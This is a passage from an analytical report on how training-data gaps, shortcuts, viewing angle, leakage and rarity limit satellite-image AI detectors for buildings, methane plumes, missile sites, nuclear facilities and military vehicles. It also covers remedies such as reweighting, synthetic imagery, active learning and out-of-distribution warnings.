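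Some buildings are also hard to see, whatever the training data contain. Google's *Mapping Africa’s Buildings with Satellite Imagery* (2021) explains that rural buildings made of natural materials can blend into their surroundings. *Mapping the world population one building at a time* (2017) reports that when researchers compared an earlier population map with a household survey in Malawi, the households missing from the map were often more remote and had smaller structures. Small size, remoteness and a shortage of similar training examples tend to occur together, so a list of missed buildings is rarely enough to tell which factor caused a miss.

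The cause of lower accuracy can be difficult to settle, as with thatched roofs in Karonga, a district of northern Malawi. In *Auditing Flood Vulnerability Geo-Intelligence Workflow for Biases*, Masinde, Gevaert and colleagues (2024) examined a system that used drone images with 11-centimetre pixels to classify roofs as thatch or iron sheet. Its overall accuracy was 81%, but it correctly identified only 49% of the thatched roofs. Only about 40 of the 1,451 buildings had thatched roofs, so the true figure could be well above or below 49%.

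*From Bias to Accountability* (Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues, 2025), a review of bias in mapping software, attributes the result to a shortage of thatched roofs in the training data. Masinde and colleagues, however, do not regard their drone images as biased, because thatch really was rare in Karonga. They blame the combination of that rarity, the resemblance between thatch and bare ground, and the limits of the software, and they add that a person can easily tell the two kinds of roof apart. On this account, the case is not training-data bias in the strict sense, because thatch was as rare where the software was used as in the training data. It also shows that software trained on perfectly representative data can still detect a rare type of target poorly, and hidden missile sites are much rarer than thatched roofs.

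The same system had a second model with a clearer fault, because its training data differed from the place of use. It classified walls in street-level photographs, but its developers trained it only on brick and concrete because they had too few usable pictures of other materials. In a survey of 955 local households, about 26% had walls of other or mixed materials, such as mud or bamboo, which the model could only mislabel as brick or concrete. Nearly half of its photographs also came from Blantyre, a city in the south of the country where concrete is probably more common.

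*A Comparative Assessment of Global Building and Settlement Datasets* (Balogun, Gevaert and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large comparison, covers seven global or near-global maps in 135 areas. It scores them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and detection rate are both high. The best map of individual buildings reached a median F1 of 0.786 across the areas. For the four maps that mark built-up ground on a grid, scores rose strongly with building density, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.75. An inspector might be looking for a lone building in the countryside, and these maps score worst in such sparsely built areas.

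Part of that pattern comes from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a map shows 80% of the real buildings everywhere and adds ten false ones in each square kilometre. F1 is 0.88 in a square kilometre with 1,000 real buildings but 0.57 in one with only ten, where the false buildings outnumber the eight correctly mapped ones. The detection rate is the same in both. A low F1 in sparsely built areas may therefore mean many false alarms, many misses or both, so anyone worried about missed sites needs the detection rate on its own.

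Measured accuracy can also fall because a map and its reference data are from different dates. When Balogun and colleagues matched the two dates more closely for one map, its average score rose by 0.06. Some apparent errors came from buildings that were built or demolished between the two dates, so changing the model's training would not have removed them.

### Missing pixels and missed plumes

The methane study by Wąsala and colleagues is the clearest case of a shortcut causing missed detections, because the detection rate recovered when the researchers weakened the shortcut. They used 9,046 images from TROPOMI, a satellite instrument that measures methane worldwide every day. Each image is 32 pixels square and each pixel covers about 7 by 5.5 kilometres, so an image covers an area roughly the size of Switzerland. Experts had checked the labels, and 56% of the images contained a methane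 plume. The researchers divided the map into blocks and put each block entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that a network could not score well by remembering places.

The simpler of their two networks found 70% of the plumes, with a precision of 78%. Those averages did not show that its detection rate was 32 points lower in images with many gaps, which became clear only when the researchers split the test images by their share of valid pixels. The false-alarm rate was also 24 points lower in those images. The network had become less likely to flag images with gaps, whether or not they contained a plume, as the shortcut would predict. If missing data had only made its results less reliable, false alarms might have risen instead.

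The researchers' first remedy, rebalancing, works within groups of training images that have similar amounts of missing data. In their example, a group contains two images with plumes and eight without. The software makes each plume image four times as likely to be drawn, so about five of every ten images drawn show plumes.

The second remedy was to fill the gaps with the middle value of the image instead of zeros. This cut the difference in detection rate to 12 points. Rebalancing alone cut it to 8, and the two remedies together cut it to about 1. The second network, which processed each type of measurement separately, had a difference of only 14 points before either remedy, although it learned from the same images. The training data made the shortcut possible, but how heavily a network relied on it depended on the network's design and on how the software filled the gaps.

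The results were harder to interpret when the researchers ran the networks on 20,965 new images from one week in March 2022. The original simple network flagged clear images 7.6 times as often as images with many gaps. After rebalancing, and with random values in the gaps, the ratio was 1.7. But the networks raised about ten times as many flags as expected, many of them in places with no known large source of methane, such as the South Pole. Nobody had labelled these images, so the extra flags in cloudy places may be real plumes or false alarms.

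Armed forces could create the same shortcut without noticing. Analysts are most certain of a launcher when the picture is clear, so the launchers they label are likely to be in clear pictures. If the examples of empty ground come from all kinds of weather, nearly all the partly clouded tiles in training will be empty, and the model can learn to use cloud as evidence that no launcher is present.

### Viewing angle, season and sharpness

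Satellites can photograph a place without passing directly over it. Maxar, which long operated the WorldView-3 satellite, says on its page *Satellite Imagery* that the ability to look sideways is extremely important for covering disasters and conflicts, because a satellite can take a picture as soon as it comes near. Many of the most urgent military images are therefore likely to be taken at a slant.

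A model trained on views from overhead could miss more targets in images taken at an angle. Seen from 45 degrees off the vertical, a launcher 4 metres tall hides 4 metres of the ground behind it and shows one of its sides, which an overhead picture barely includes. The satellite is also farther away, so each pixel covers more ground. How much the detection rate falls depends on the model and the target, and a developer can measure it only with test images whose viewing angle is recorded, such as the Satellogic images in EarthView.

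A training set can miss a season by accident. All the Satellogic images were taken between 1 July and 30 December 2022, so none are from January to March, when snow covers the most ground in the northern hemisphere. Velazquez and colleagues spaced four of the ten Sentinel images of each place three months apart to cover the seasons. But each pixel in those images is ten metres or more across, so a launcher 15 metres long would span only one or two pixels. Training a model on both parts would therefore include few sharp images of deep winter.

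Test scores also depend on how precisely a model has to place its answer. In tests by Balogun and colleagues, the World Settlement Footprint Tracker map scored 0.904 using squares 100 metres wide, though it marked nearly three times as much built-up area as there really was. At ten metres, the best score of any map they tested was 0.680. The 100-metre result is reliable enough to show which valley contains buildings, but not to find one new building inside a large compound.

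### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Foundation models learn from far more images than the models in the original *WILDS* tests, so one might expect them to have fewer blind spots. The geographic-bias scores of Wang and colleagues allow a partial check. To calculate one type of score, the researchers draw circles on a map of the test results and divide each circle into squares. They then compare the mix of right and wrong answers in each square with the mix in the whole circle:

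score = sum over all squares of (*nₖ* ÷ *n*) × *D*(whole circle, square *k*),

where *nₖ* is the number of test images in square *k*, *n* is the number in the circle, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is zero if the model does equally well in every square, and it rises as the errors cluster in particular places. The overall score is an average over all the circles, weighted by the number of images in each.

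The researchers tested two foundation models built for satellite images, CROMA and SatMAE, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o, which can answer questions about pictures. The table gives results for the versions of CROMA and SatMAE that they fully adapted to each task. Each cell gives accuracy, then the bias score. The scores can be compared along a row but not down a column, because the size of the squares varied.

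| Test images | GPT-4o | CROMA | SatMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| fMoW categories, Sentinel images | 5.7%; 3.8 | 52.7%; 61.5 | 64.8%; 2.2 |
| WorldStrat, first set of categories | 41.3%; 7.9 | 60.8%; 12.9 | 52.4%; 0.06 |
| WorldStrat, second set of categories | 51.9%; 3.8 | 69.6%; 7.6 | 66.6%; 0.07 |
| EuroSAT (Europe only) | 44.9%; 2.6 | 97.4%; 0.25 | 74.3%; 0.03 |

CROMA was more accurate than SatMAE on three of the four tests, but its errors were more geographically clustered on all four. A buyer who chose the more accurate model would usually have chosen the one with larger geographic gaps. Relying on the bias score alone can also mislead. In its first result, GPT-4o was wrong about 94% of the time, which left little room for it to do worse in one place than in another.

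Wang and colleagues conclude that foundation models had much lower bias scores than specialised ones, but their figures only partly support this. On the fMoW categories, the specialised models had bias scores of about 14, far below the 61.5 of CROMA, a foundation model. The two kinds of model were also tested on different images, and the circles had a radius of about 320 kilometres for the specialised models and 64 kilometres for the foundation models, so the comparison is rough at best.

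GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was tested on coarse images, so its results are a poor guide to what the general-purpose models of late 2026 can do. The tests also don't isolate the effect of model size, which would require comparing small and large versions of the same model trained on the same images. *Accuracy on the Line* found that accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with accuracy on shifted data across many models. If that still holds, better models should miss fewer things in unfamiliar places too. But a model can improve everywhere and keep the same gap between places. Developers evidently still see a gap, since *FairRSFM* (October 2026) proposes a method for reducing foundation models' bias between natural environments. On this evidence, newer models have probably raised accuracy in many places without reliably narrowing the gaps between them.

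### From civilian images to military models

How far these results apply depends on who is using the images. NATO and the IAEA buy commercial images, so the uneven coverage of commercial archives affects them directly. The United States has its own reconnaissance satellites and chooses what they photograph, so its archive is probably uneven in a different way, with many pictures of known foreign bases and few of the land between them. A model trained on such an archive might do well in places where civilian models do badly, but still miss a launcher that had left its base.

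Military models probably miss targets for the same reasons, but not necessarily at the same rate. The later images in the *WILDS* test and the rebalanced methane images changed what a model learned, and that process does not depend on whether the target is a shopping mall or a missile. But an accuracy of 32% at choosing among 62 types of land use cannot be converted into a detection rate for launchers. A military developer may have sharper images, better labels and a single type of target to learn, which could narrow the gap.

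Nobody in the civilian tests was trying to hide, so those tests leave out one of the main reasons a military model might fail. A thatched roof resembles bare ground by accident, whereas a missile crew chooses its netting and parking place to avoid being noticed.

Armed forces can use the same method even where the numbers do not apply. Wąsala and colleagues found the blind spot by sorting their existing test images by the number of missing pixels. An organisation with a classified test set could sort it by cloud, region, season or viewing angle without releasing any images.

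## Tests on images of nuclear and military targets

Researchers who test models on missile sites, warships or nuclear plants have far fewer examples than those who work on houses and shopping malls. The land-use test in *WILDS* had 76,863 training images, whereas a search for missile sites in China had training images of only 94 sites. With so few examples, developers often test a model on cases that closely resemble its training data, so its score can be much higher than its detection rate on unfamiliar sites.

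### Why examples are scarce

Some types of nuclear plant are rare. One example is the conversion plant, which usually turns uranium concentrate into the gas that enrichment plants need. *Explainability in Satellite Based Remote Sensing of Nuclear Facilities* (Avalos, 2023), from a project at Texas A&M University, reports 12 conversion plants in total. Half of them were unavailable to the project, which relied on open sources such as Google Earth. If a developer saved all 12 for testing and the model detected every one, the result would show only that its miss rate was below about 22%, at 95% confidence. With six plants, the limit would be 39%.

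Plants of the same type can also look different. Avalos points out that conversion plants do not all make the same product. Mines are more common, but they extract uranium in different ways, so images of open pits do little to help a model recognise a field of wells.

Governments sometimes alter images to hide sensitive places. Parada and colleagues mention a Swedish state agency that edited aerial photographs to cover a government organisation's headquarters with fake trees and fields. A model trained on such a picture would learn that the place was countryside.

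Even carefully checked labels can be uncertain. For *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri started from an open list of surface-to-air missile sites around the world. One person checked each place on a satellite image, and a more experienced analyst reviewed the result. Even then, they often could not tell from a single image whether a site was active, because crews move the launch vehicles between sites or park them in sheds. They therefore accepted a place as a missile site if it had several launch areas and other features in a recognisable pattern.

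Because of this choice, the model learned the layout of launch pads and roads, which stays in place when the missiles leave. A mobile launcher parked at the edge of a snowy wood has no such layout around it, so a high detection rate for missile sites is weak evidence that a model could find the launcher.

The Texas A&M project shows how little a model may learn from a few examples. The project set out to cover seven types of facility, from mines to reprocessing plants, but had fewer than 500 images and only five unique ones for each type. A standard network classified 40% to 50% of the images correctly. If all seven types were equally common in the test, random guessing would be right about 14% of the time, so the network had learned something, but its accuracy was far too low for an inspector to rely on.

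Avalos also listed features that a model might use to recognise each type. For mines that dissolve uranium underground, the list includes evaporation ponds, pipelines, wells and "desert or sandy environment". A network could use the desert setting as a shortcut, which would make it more likely to miss a mine of the same kind in grassland.

Avalos got much better results with few-shot learning, in which a model compares a new image with fewer than ten examples of each type. This requires fewer training images, but a developer still needs plenty of other images to measure the miss rate. Some researchers make artificial images to ease the shortage. Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues did this for a verification exercise, described in *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024).

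### Leakage between training and test images

Suppose an archive holds ten pictures of each of 50 missile sites, and a developer picks 100 of the 500 pictures at random for testing. Every site in the test will almost certainly also appear in the training images. The model can then score well by memorising details such as a bend in a nearby road, which will not help it find a new site. Engineers call this leakage, because the training data contains information about the test cases.

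Developers can prevent this form of leakage by putting all the pictures of a site on the same side of the split, as Wąsala and colleagues did with whole blocks of the map in their methane study. A stricter test holds out all the sites in one country or of one design. The right test depends on what the model will be used for. The data company Scale describes a detector that tracks known missile sites and is designed to use earlier images of the same place, which an analyst has already labelled. Testing such a detector on familiar sites is reasonable, but the score would be a poor guide to how well it could find new ones.

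In August 2023, researchers at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab found a Chinese collection of 608 warship pictures on a public website for sharing training data. Labels on the pictures mark the radars and missile launchers of American and allied ships. The collection is called Zhousidun ("Zeus's Shield"), the Chinese term for Aegis, the American naval system for defence against aircraft and missiles. The account name suggests that the collection came from ShanghaiTech University, but Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, could not tell whether a military scientist or a student had made it.

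Gupta and colleagues trained a widely used detector on 557 of the pictures and tested it on the other 51. It scored 0.926 for mean average precision, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the objects with few false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered.

The researchers did not regard this as a realistic test. The 51 pictures came from the same public sources as the others, mostly news and military websites and Google Earth, and many probably show ships that the model had trained on. The researchers identified 64 ships from their hull numbers, including 48 American Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. If the pictures without a readable number show much the same ships, the collection has nine or ten pictures of each ship. The uploaders had split the collection into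 training and test sets, and nothing suggests that they kept all the pictures of a ship in the same set.

For a second test, the researchers built a computer model of the USS Arleigh Burke at sea and rendered it from many angles. The score fell by about half across all angles, and by more in the satellite-like views.

| Viewing angle of the computer-made images | Mean average precision | Detection rate | Precision |
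|---|---|---|---|
| All angles | 0.45 | 26% | 87% |
| Oblique | 0.49 | 31% | 86% |
| Almost straight down, as from a satellite | 0.34 | 18% | 92% |

The detector missed more than four out of five radars and launchers in the satellite-like views. But nine out of ten of its flags were correct, so an organisation that checked only the flags would think the model was excellent.

An unfamiliar ship design cannot explain the fall, because the Zhousidun collection includes the Arleigh Burke. Viewing angle explains only part of it, because about three quarters of the fall had already occurred in oblique views, which were common in the training pictures. Some of the rest may come from testing on computer graphics, where a detector trained on photographs can fail for reasons that would not arise with a real ship. The website had also squashed the training pictures into squares, which changed the ships'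 proportions. The experiment shows that a score can be far too optimistic when the test images come from the same narrow collection as the training images, but it does not show how much of the fall would occur with new photographs.

Gupta and colleagues doubt that any armed force would use a detector this weak, but they think a developer could make it powerful by adding a small number of real images from better sensors. If they are right, a narrow collection of images is still a useful start for a developer who knows what it lacks.

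### New missile sites in the same country

The Missouri researchers ran a fairer test. They searched about 94,000 square kilometres of the Chinese coast opposite Taiwan, an area roughly the size of Portugal. The open list included 14 missile sites there, which they kept out of the training data because including them could have artificially raised the detection rate. They turned the remaining 94 Chinese sites into nearly 900,000 training images by rotating, flipping and shifting the pictures and adding black-and-white copies. These variations helped the model recognise a site whichever way it faced, but they added no new site designs.

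Three students with some experience of satellite images first searched the area by eye. They took about 60 hours on average and found two sites that were not on the list, which brought the total to 16. The model then examined 19.7 million overlapping tiles and flagged 9,278 of them. Software merged neighbouring flags into 2,079 candidate locations, of which 15 were real missile sites, a precision of 0.7%. This is close to the 0.8% in the hypothetical search for ten sites in a million tiles.

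The low precision did little harm because people could reject most of the false alarms at a glance. Four novices reviewed all the candidates in 42 minutes on average, or just over a second each. They found 86% of the 16 sites, compared with 85% for the students who had searched by eye. Two analysts with more experience found all 15 sites that the software showed them.

The model flagged the sixteenth site with a score of 99.999%, but in only one tile. The merging software discarded isolated flags, so the site never reached the analysts. All six people who used the software missed it, although all three students who searched by eye had found it. The model itself had worked, so the training data did not cause the error, and collecting more pictures of missile sites would not have fixed it.

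The model detected all 16 sites, which is good evidence that it could find new sites in a part of the country where it had not been trained. But 16 detections show only that the miss rate was below about 17%. The researchers also had no independent way to find sites that everyone had overlooked, so the true number of sites could be higher.

The model raised far fewer false alarms in the search than the researchers' earlier tests had suggested. At the threshold they chose, it had wrongly flagged 1.6% of the empty test tiles, but in the search it flagged less than 0.05% of all tiles. The empty test tiles all came from 5 kilometres away from a missile site, and such places may look more like missile sites than most of the countryside does.

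The researchers left about 5% of the area out of the model's search because it had only coarser images, with pixels two metres or more across. Most of this land was rural and thinly populated. The students had searched it and found no missile sites, so leaving it out probably did not affect the results, though in another search such land might well contain a hidden plant.

By 2020, further work had improved the search of the same area of China by detecting the parts of a missile site and combining the results. This cut the error rate by more than 85% while still finding all 16 sites. The locations of those sites were already public by then, so a search of a new area would have been a stronger test.

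### Buildings at nuclear sites

Models can also help inspectors with a more modest task: outlining the buildings in an image so that an analyst can compare them with a declared layout. In *Deep learning applications on satellite imagery datasets for nuclear nonproliferation and counter-proliferation*, Han, Ha and colleagues (2025) at Seoul National University of Science and Technology (SeoulTech) trained a network to do this. They combined an open dataset with their own images of well-known nuclear complexes. The network classifies each pixel as part of a structure or not.

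Han and colleagues then tried the network on images of nuclear facilities from various sources. They report that it worked well in distinct and complex surroundings and extracted most of the structures of interest, with some false alarms. They expect it to reduce analysts' workload substantially. If the tested complexes were also among the training images, the network could have learned those particular buildings, and the result may not apply to an unfamiliar plant.

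The researchers measured accuracy both by pixel and by object, which can give very different results. At a site with one hall 100 metres square and ten sheds 10 metres square, a network that found only the hall would detect 91% of the building pixels but only 9% of the buildings. An inspector looking for a small new annexe needs the per-object figure.

Outlining buildings also reduces the need for nuclear examples, because a network can learn what roofs look like from images of ordinary towns. But an outline doesn't show what happens inside a building. If an enrichment plant looked like any other industrial building, someone would still need other evidence to decide that it was worth a closer look.

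### Unfamiliar countries and designs

The Missouri researchers also trained a model on missile sites worldwide. Their collection had 2,209 sites, with 779 in Europe and Russia but only 96 in the Americas. Egypt alone had 357, while Iran had 60 and North Korea had 54. The researchers divided the collection into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The best version detected about 94% of the sites.

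There was only one picture of each site, so the model was not tested on sites it had trained on. But the five parts were drawn from the whole collection, so a model tested on Iranian sites would have trained on other Iranian ones. The 94% is therefore an estimate for new sites in countries already in the training data. To test the model on an unfamiliar country, the researchers could have trained it on everything except North Korea's 54 sites and then tested it on those. With only 54 sites, even a perfect score would have been consistent with a miss rate of up to about 5%.

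The researchers removed 361 sites, 14% of all the valid ones, from both training and testing because their launch pads were too spread out to fit in the small tiles the network accepted. No reported accuracy figure covers these larger sites. If site size correlates with missile type, the model could perform poorly on the types found at larger sites, and the test results would not show it.

There is some evidence that the China model could cope with an unfamiliar design. One of the two new sites that the students found had its launch pads in a semicircle facing Taiwan, a layout unlike any of the more than 100 other Chinese sites in the collection. The model flagged it, and five of the six analysts who used the software accepted it. However, a single success is compatible with almost any miss rate, and the site still had the usual pads and roads, though in a new arrangement.

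When the researchers trained their networks on colour images and tested them on black-and-white ones, average accuracy fell by less than 1.2 percentage points. They concluded that the networks relied mainly on shapes.

Marcum and colleagues argue that separate models for each region or country may work better where sites look different. Their China model trained on less than a twentieth as many sites as their worldwide model but had a higher average accuracy, 98.2% compared with 96.4%. But they tested the China model on Chinese sites and the worldwide model on sites everywhere, so the Chinese sites may simply have been easier. The detection rates differed by less than three percentage points, or two or three sites out of 94. The researchers would have had to test both models on the same Chinese sites to settle the question.

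A separate model for each country would also need enough examples from that country, and the collection has only 12 sites in Cuba and 8 in Peru. Training on the worldwide collection first and then adapting the model to a country's few known sites might work better, but the Missouri experiments did not compare the two approaches.

Sara Al-Sayed, an engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and advocacy group, studies how such imbalances could affect relations between nuclear powers. The group's profile *Sara Al-Sayed* describes work on how biased training data might affect the interpretation of images of strategic weapons, and lists a 2026 article on trustworthy AI analysis of satellite images for arms control. The question would matter more if governments adopted the plan in *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) to verify limits on American and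 Russian nuclear forces by satellite instead of through on-site inspections.

Differences in a model's detection rate between countries could matter even if its average rate was high. Suppose two countries each have 100 launchers, and a model finds 95 in one and 80 in the other because it trained on more pictures of the first country's designs. The average detection rate is 87.5%, but two equal forces would appear to differ by 15 launchers. An analyst who knew the detection rate for each country could correct each count by dividing it by that rate. Measuring the rates would require a separate set of test images for each country, showing sites the model had never seen.

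## Experiments with remedies: more data, synthetic images and warning signals

A developer who knows that a model performs poorly on certain images can change its training data to improve it. If nobody knows where the weaknesses are, the organisation using the model needs a warning when an image is unlike the training data, or a way to find what the model missed afterwards. Researchers have tested several remedies, mostly on civilian images, and each leaves some blind spots.

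### Rebalancing the training data

The cheapest remedy uses images the developer already has. The training software can draw some examples more often, which worked well in the methane study, or give them more weight when it averages the error. *FairRSFM* compares corrections of this general type on three foundation models for satellite images: Prithvi-EO-2.0, SatMAE and DOFA. The researchers sorted four civilian datasets into six types of natural region, such as desert. They left each model's encoder unchanged and trained only the final part, which turns the encoder's summary of an image into an answer.

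On a dataset with 43 categories of land cover, Prithvi had an F1 score of 60.1 out of 100 overall but 46.1 in its worst region, grassland and scrub. A shortage of training images does not explain the low score, because grassland and scrub had 6,291 images, while dense evergreen forest had 356 and scored 61.1. A developer who relied only on image counts would therefore have tried to improve results in the wrong region.

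The researchers' own correction changes the encoder's summaries, each of which is a list of about a thousand numbers. If images of grassland and forest have different average summaries, the final part of the model can come to depend on that difference. The correction removes it:

corrected summary = *P*(*z* − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀),

where *z* is the summary of one image, *μ*₁ is the average for its region and *μ*₀ is the average of all the regional averages. The subtraction gives every region the same average. *P* then deletes the directions along which the regional averages differed.

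The correction raised Prithvi's score in the worst region from 46.1 to 50.3 and its overall score from 60.1 to 62.8. Its score in dense evergreen forest fell from 61.1 to 54.0, though the test had only 14 images of such forest. On another dataset, where the model had to classify every pixel, the correction lowered both the overall score and the worst region's score. The researchers suggest that the deleted directions also held useful information about land cover. The correction raised the worst region's score in eight of the 12 combinations of model and dataset and lowered it in four.

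Reweighting gave smaller but steadier gains. The software starts by giving more weight to regions with fewer images. After each pass through the training data it adjusts the weights according to how well the model does in each region on a separate set of images:

new weight = old weight × [1 + 0.5 × (average score − region's score) ÷ average score].

A region that scores 20% below average gains 10% in weight before the software rescales all the weights. The worst region's score rose in all 12 combinations, but by two points or less in ten of them. The two larger gains, of about 7 and 8 points, came from a dataset with only 25 test images of the region that had been weakest. Scores in other regions sometimes fell as the worst region improved. On the 43 land-cover categories, Prithvi gained 1.9 points in its worst region but lost 2.0 overall.

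Both methods need someone to define the groups in advance. Sorting images by natural region would not show that a model misses a new launcher in a familiar desert. Weighting cannot help a model detect a design that is missing from the training images.

### Computer-made images

Where real examples are scarce, developers can make artificial ones. *RarePlanes* (Shermeyer, Hossler and colleagues, 2020) was an early large test of this on aircraft. It combined 253 real WorldView-3 images, showing about 14,700 aircraft, with 50,000 simulated images showing about 630,000. A detector trained on the real images had a mean average precision of 73 out of 100, against 55 for one trained only on simulated images. A third detector, trained on the simulated images and then on about a tenth of the real ones, scored 69.

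Shermeyer and colleagues concluded that simulated images greatly reduce the need for real ones. But they did not report how a detector would do with the same tenth of the real images and no simulated ones, so it is unclear how much the simulated images added. Some airfields also appeared in both the training and the test images, on different dates. The detector trained on simulated images and a tenth of the real ones did nearly as well overall as the one trained on all the real images, but the gap was uneven. When sorting civil aircraft by size, it came within about one point on large aircraft but fell ten points short on small ones.

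Nuclear inspectors have fewer real images. In 2023 Sandia National Laboratories, which works for the US Department of Energy, introduced Limbo, a set of one million computer-generated images of containers for uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants process. Limbo also includes hundreds of real photographs for testing. The images show the containers at close range, as an inspector or a surveillance camera would see them, so results from Limbo apply to satellite images only by analogy.

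In *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall first trained and tested ten networks on computer-made images of one type of container. Precision and detection rate were both above 85%. When they trained networks on computer-made images of a second type and tested them on real photographs, precision was about 28% and the detection rate about 50%. Some of the difference may be because the second type of container is less distinctive.

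The networks had mistaken many other round objects for containers, so the researchers added computer-generated images of propane tanks, beer kegs and drums as counter-examples. Precision doubled to about 58%, but the detection rate fell from about 50% to about 35%. An inspector who looked only at false alarms would have preferred the new networks, even though they missed more containers.

Gastelum and colleagues concluded that such models generally learn the wrong things from their training data. People easily recognise the containers in both real and synthetic images. The models did much worse on the real ones, so they must have relied on details that people ignore. Shead (2024), in *Reducing the Feature Distance between Real and Synthetic Data*, has since explored ways to measure and reduce the differences between the two kinds of image. Synthetic data also poses a political difficulty.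 Hyuk Kim (2024) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* that states without nuclear weapons may be reluctant to accept surveillance by models trained on synthetic data, because it is uncertain whether such models would perform reliably in all of those states.

*Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (Spanier, Hoeser and Kuenzer, 2025) provides a fairer test of synthetic satellite images. The researchers trained a detector on radar images of four sea areas and tested it on three others. Only 271 of the 5,521 training labels marked clusters of connected platforms. After they added enough synthetic examples to bring single platforms, clusters and wind turbines to 5,000 each, the detection rate for clusters rose from 49% to 59%. For platforms of all kinds, misses fell from 573 to 437 and false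 alarms from 657 to 348.

A detector trained only on 15,000 synthetic examples found only 13 of the 3,960 platforms. Spanier and colleagues did not test showing the detector the 271 real clusters more often, so part of the gain may have come from better balance in the training data rather than the new images. Many of the remaining misses were platforms smaller than 100 square metres, about the area of a single pixel. The sensor causes these misses, so more training data would probably do little to reduce them.

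### A few real examples

A foundation model has already learned to recognise edges, shapes and textures from millions of images, so a developer may need only a few examples to adapt it to a new object. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The researchers adapted a detector built on a foundation model to 15 types of military vehicle, such as the Leopard tank. Its mean average precision was 62.9 out of 100 with 8 real photographs of each type, and 83.1 with 24. The researchers used ten more photographs of each type to choose the best version of the detector, so the total number needed was somewhat larger.

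They then used the same photographs to adapt FLUX, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. The method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the large model's numbers alone and trains a small addition to them:

*W*(new) = *W* + *BA*,

where *W* is a large table of numbers and *B* and *A* are two thin ones. Delgado-Rosa, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites*, give an example in which *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, the developer trains 160,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

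The table shows how the vehicle detector scored on real photographs after training on different mixtures.

| Training images | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and generated from outlines | 76.0 | 88.2 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, generated from outlines, and 3D simulation | 82.7 | 89.3 |

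With 8 real photographs of each type, adding the best mixture of artificial images helped about as much as adding 16 more real photographs of each type. With 24, the mixture added only 6 points. An army that can obtain a couple of dozen good pictures of a new vehicle should probably do that before turning to artificial images.

When Fokkinga and colleagues asked the image generator for a vehicle seen at an angle or half hidden behind rocks, it tended to draw the vehicle from the front or slightly to one side. Outlines taken from 3D models corrected this, but developers can model only vehicles whose shape they know. Most of the test photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was easy to find, and the researchers attribute most of the improvement to better sorting of vehicles into types. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that generated images would reduce the number of vehicles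 missed in satellite images.

Delgado-Rosa and colleagues added about 2,200 generated helicopter images to a set of overhead aircraft images in which helicopters were the rare category. This raised the detector's F1 score for helicopters from 0.68 to 0.81. The increase may overstate the gain on real helicopters, because the test seems to have included generated or altered images. Military aircraft outnumber helicopters four to one in the original dataset, but the results cover about 5,400 military aircraft and 3,900 helicopters. An earlier version of the detector, which missed 31% of helicopters, also labelled the generated images automatically. Any helicopters it missed in those images would have entered the training data as background.

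*Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites two studies in which models trained on generated images did worse than models trained on real ones, and advises great caution. *Synthetic-to-Real Imagery Substitution and Augmentation for Multispectral Landmine Detection* (2026) treats the best ratio of synthetic to real images as an open question.

### Labelling the hardest cases

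In active learning, a model scores a large collection of unlabelled images, and analysts label the ones that are hardest for it to classify, usually those with scores near the threshold. The developer retrains the model on the new labels and repeats the process.

For rare targets this can save a lot of labelling. In the earlier example of ten sites in a million tiles, 1,000 tiles chosen at random would contain 0.01 sites on average. Lowering the threshold from high to medium brought in about 9,000 more tiles containing 0.9 sites. If analysts labelled 1,000 of those, they would find 0.1 sites on average, ten times as many, but they would still usually find none.

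The Limbo researchers, Gastelum and colleagues, did something similar by hand, studying their models' errors and making new images to correct them. For example, detectors trained on single containers performed poorly on containers in rows, and their scores improved after the researchers added rows to the training images. But the researchers could see what their models had missed only because they had labelled every test photograph themselves, and an organisation searching for unknown sites has no such labels.

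Analysts can also recheck images where a model's output differs from the existing label. Delgado-Rosa and colleagues found that some of their detector's apparent false alarms were real aircraft that the labellers had missed. In one scene, the labels marked 13 aircraft and the detector found 14.

Active learning does not catch objects that the model confidently misses. It asks analysts to label the tiles the model is unsure about, so they would not be asked to label a launcher that the model scored very low and treated as empty ground. The labelled tiles are also deliberately unrepresentative, so the organisation cannot calculate a detection rate from them without correcting for how it chose them.

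### Warnings that an image is unfamiliar

An uncertainty estimate is useful only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. *FairRSFM* tests this with a standard measure called calibration error. The researchers sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. When SatMAE classified ten types of land, the average gap was 3 percentage points after ordinary training and 16 points after the correction that removes regional differences. The same correction had raised the worst region's score from 74.5 to 76.6. A correction that improves results in the weakest region can therefore make the model's confidence a worse guide to its remaining errors.

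Those figures come from clear images similar to the training data. Lehmann and colleagues found that sending low-confidence cases to a person failed to catch the errors when the images had simulated cloud.

Out-of-distribution detection estimates how unusual an image is, regardless of the model's answer. One common method measures the distance between the encoder's summary of a new image and the nearest summaries of training images. The developer sets a limit that, say, 1% of familiar images exceed. In a search of a million familiar tiles, the detector would then falsely flag about 10,000. Checking them at a minute each would take about 167 hours.

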